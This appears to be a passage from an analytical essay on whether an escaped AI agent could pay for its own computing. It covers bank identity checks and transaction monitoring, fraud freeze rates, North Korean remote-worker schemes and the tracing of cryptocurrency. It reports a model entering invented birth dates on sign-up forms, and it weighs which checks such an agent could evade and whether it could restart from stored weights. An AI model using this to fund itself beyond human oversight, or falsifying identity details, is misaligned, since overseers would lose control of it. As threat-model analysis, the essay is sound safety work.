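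People already earn money from crime with AI's help. The FBI's complaints for 2025 include 22,364 that mention AI, with $893 million in losses. Those cases show how much a criminal using a model might earn, but not whether the model could do so without the human.

### What do banks and card companies check?

A bank begins by identifying the customer. In the US, it collects and verifies a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and compares the name with sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify the people who own or control it.

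Identity checks can be a serious obstacle for an AI agent. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that AISI designed to measure whether models could replicate on their own, includes tasks on obtaining money and other resources. The five models tested in 2025 could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks. Andon Labs gave each of its AI-run businesses a bank account and a debit card, so the agents didn't have to pass identity checks to get them. Even so, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented birth date on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

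Criminals can use an account held in a real person's name. In March 2025, a victim in Missouri who was buying a property sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner had also fallen for a scam and had instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. An identity check when the account was opened might have found nothing wrong, because the owner was a real customer.

The next step is transaction monitoring, in which software compares each payment with the customer's usual activity and with known patterns of crime, such as money that arrives from many strangers and leaves within hours. If the software raises an alert and a bank employee finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a report with the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. The bank can't tell the customer about the report, and it may keep the account open.

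Most alerts don't lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. The institutions reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept count, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. Together, these rates imply about one follow-up for every 625 alerts. The banks want lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so this figure understates how useful the reports are. But it gives an idea of how much innocent activity triggers alerts.

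A card payment gives the customer's bank, the card network and the merchant's bank a record of the merchant, its type of business, the amount and the time. They use software mainly to look for stolen cards. If a cardholder disputes a charge and gets the money back, the merchant usually bears the loss, so a cloud provider has its own reason to be wary of a new customer with a suspicious card. However, $35,000 a month exceeds many card limits, and a customer spending that much would more likely pay by bank transfer.

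None of these records shows which model the customer is running. A company that pays a cloud provider $35,000 a month looks like a small AI start-up, and one that pays $315,000 looks like a larger one. If the money is legitimate and the account holder passes identity checks, the bank has little reason to ask more. The large cluster would attract questions mainly because a supplier would want proof that a new customer can pay $44 million every month.

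### How much criminal money gets stopped?

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, banks can often freeze it. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The rate was about 61% for domestic transfers ($507 million of $833 million) and, by subtraction, about 52% for international ones.

In the Missouri case, the first freeze also prevented a second theft. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked the payment with the sending bank, which recalled it. That sum would have covered 19 months' rent on the single rack.

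But the 58% applies only to the incidents the team took on, in which someone had usually noticed the fraud in time. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI that year, 31 times what the team froze.

Estimated seizure rates for criminal money as a whole are far lower. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol found that EU countries provisionally froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and ultimately confiscated about 1.1%. Both estimates are old and depend on guesses about the total, which nobody can observe. Still, they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for seizures to be a large cost to an operator.

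This kind of recovery is also poorly suited to rent, because banks start most freezes after a victim complains, and a cloud provider that is paid on time has no reason to complain.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to raise money for its weapons programme. Many work from China or Russia. These workers are a close comparison for an AI agent trying to fund itself, because they do real computer work for steady pay while hiding who they are.

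A UN panel of experts estimated in 2024 that the workers bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. The large cluster's rent of $526 million a year would take up nearly 90% of the high estimate. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over an operation that employed at least 130 workers and earned at least $88 million in about six years. That averages about $9,400 a month per worker, close to the $10,000 that managers demanded. At $10,000 a month each, four salaries would pay for the single server, 32 for the rack and about 4,400 for the cluster.

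Wages are among the least suspicious payments a bank handles. They arrive regularly from a legitimate employer, in plausible amounts, and the employer believes it has verified the recipient's identity. The North Korean schemes could therefore run for years. Christina Chapman, an American who pleaded guilty to helping the workers, kept their company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the US. From October 2020 to October 2023, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in over $17 million. That is about $475,000 a month, one and a half times the rent for the rack.

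Some payment records contained clues. Wages for several supposed employees went into Chapman's accounts, and tax authorities recorded income for people who had never done the jobs. These clues were much easier to interpret once investigators knew about Chapman. An employer sees only its own payment to one employee, and a bank doesn't know who is doing the work.

Employers often had more direct evidence. The security company KnowBe4 hired one of these workers in 2024 after a background check and four video interviews. Its security team contained his laptop within half an hour of his first attempt to load malware on it. In 2025, the FBI also used complaints to identify dozens of victim companies. Searches then led to more equipment and accounts. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that investigators had searched 29 suspected laptop farms, places like Chapman's home, in 16 states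 and seized 29 financial accounts.

An AI agent could avoid some of the mistakes that exposed these workers, but it would still need a person to receive a laptop or appear in an office, and that person could talk or attract attention. An escaped model would also have to find or replace the recruiters, experienced launderers and government protection that North Korea provides. But it could work for several employers at once without getting tired, and it would need only a few jobs to keep running.

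### Does cryptocurrency remove the barrier?

An operator who already has cryptocurrency can pay for some computing without using a bank. Some online marketplaces match customers with owners of spare machines and take payment in crypto, and some ordinary cloud providers accept it too.

The part of this market that shows up on public ledgers is small. Messari, a crypto research firm, put the 2025 revenue of all blockchain-based infrastructure networks, including storage and wireless as well as computing, at about $72 million, or $6 million a month. A month's rent would be about 0.6% of that for the single server, about 5% for the rack, and seven times the total for the cluster. The whole market is larger, because some networks report much higher sales under ordinary business contracts that don't appear on the ledgers, but customers usually have to give a name to sign one.

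Payments between AI agents are smaller still. The developer in Poland counted 15,155 services in one registry built for such payments, with a total volume of about $32,000 in 30 days. That total is slightly less than a month's rent for one server. A single seller of gift cards received 68% of it.

Identity checks vary by seller. A marketplace may identify a customer only by a wallet, but a conventional provider will usually ask for a name even if it accepts crypto. Exchanges, which swap coins for ordinary money, have to verify their customers in the US, the EU and many other places. An operator who buys coins on an exchange therefore goes through much the same check as at a bank, but one who earns or steals them does not. The machine's owner will probably need to exchange the coins at some point to pay bills, which creates a record of the owner, though not necessarily of the customer.

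Most blockchains are public ledgers, so anyone can see the amount and time of each payment and the sending and receiving wallets. A wallet that sends $35,000 to a known computing marketplace every month would leave a permanent trail. Analysts group wallets that appear to have the same owner and follow the money back to a theft or forward to an exchange. In testimony to the US Senate, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis said such tracing can also identify other victims. *Crypto crime*, by the rival firm TRM Labs, describes a network that alerts exchanges as soon as investigators flag an address.

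Analysts still need a reason to flag a payment. TRM Labs links crime to 1.2% of the crypto payments it could attribute in 2025, and The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* cites Chainalysis' figure of less than 1%. Both firms can count only the wallets they have already connected to a crime. If the operator's coins came from honest work or an unreported theft, the rent would look like any other purchase. Payments in Monero would be hard to trace wherever the money came from.

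Thieves may keep most of the money they steal even when the theft is public. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI publicly blamed them within a week. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced and less than 4% was frozen. The traceable part alone would have paid for the large cluster for nearly two years.

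Stablecoins are easier to stop because the largest issuers can freeze the coins in any wallet. A stablecoin's issuer promises to exchange it for ordinary money, usually one dollar per coin. Stablecoins made up 84% of illicit crypto payments in 2025, or about $129 billion. Tether, the biggest issuer, froze about $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2025, according to the compliance company AMLBot. That is an average of $1.1 billion a year, or just under 1% of illicit stablecoin payments in 2025. Without the rouble-backed token, which Tether doesn't control, the share would be about 3%. The risk of a freeze is therefore low, but an operator who kept a year's server rent in one stablecoin wallet could lose all $420,000 at once.

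Paying in crypto also leaves the operator dependent on whoever owns the machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that shutting down the host can disable an agent however much money it holds. But an agent with a copy of its weights stored elsewhere could use its money to start again.
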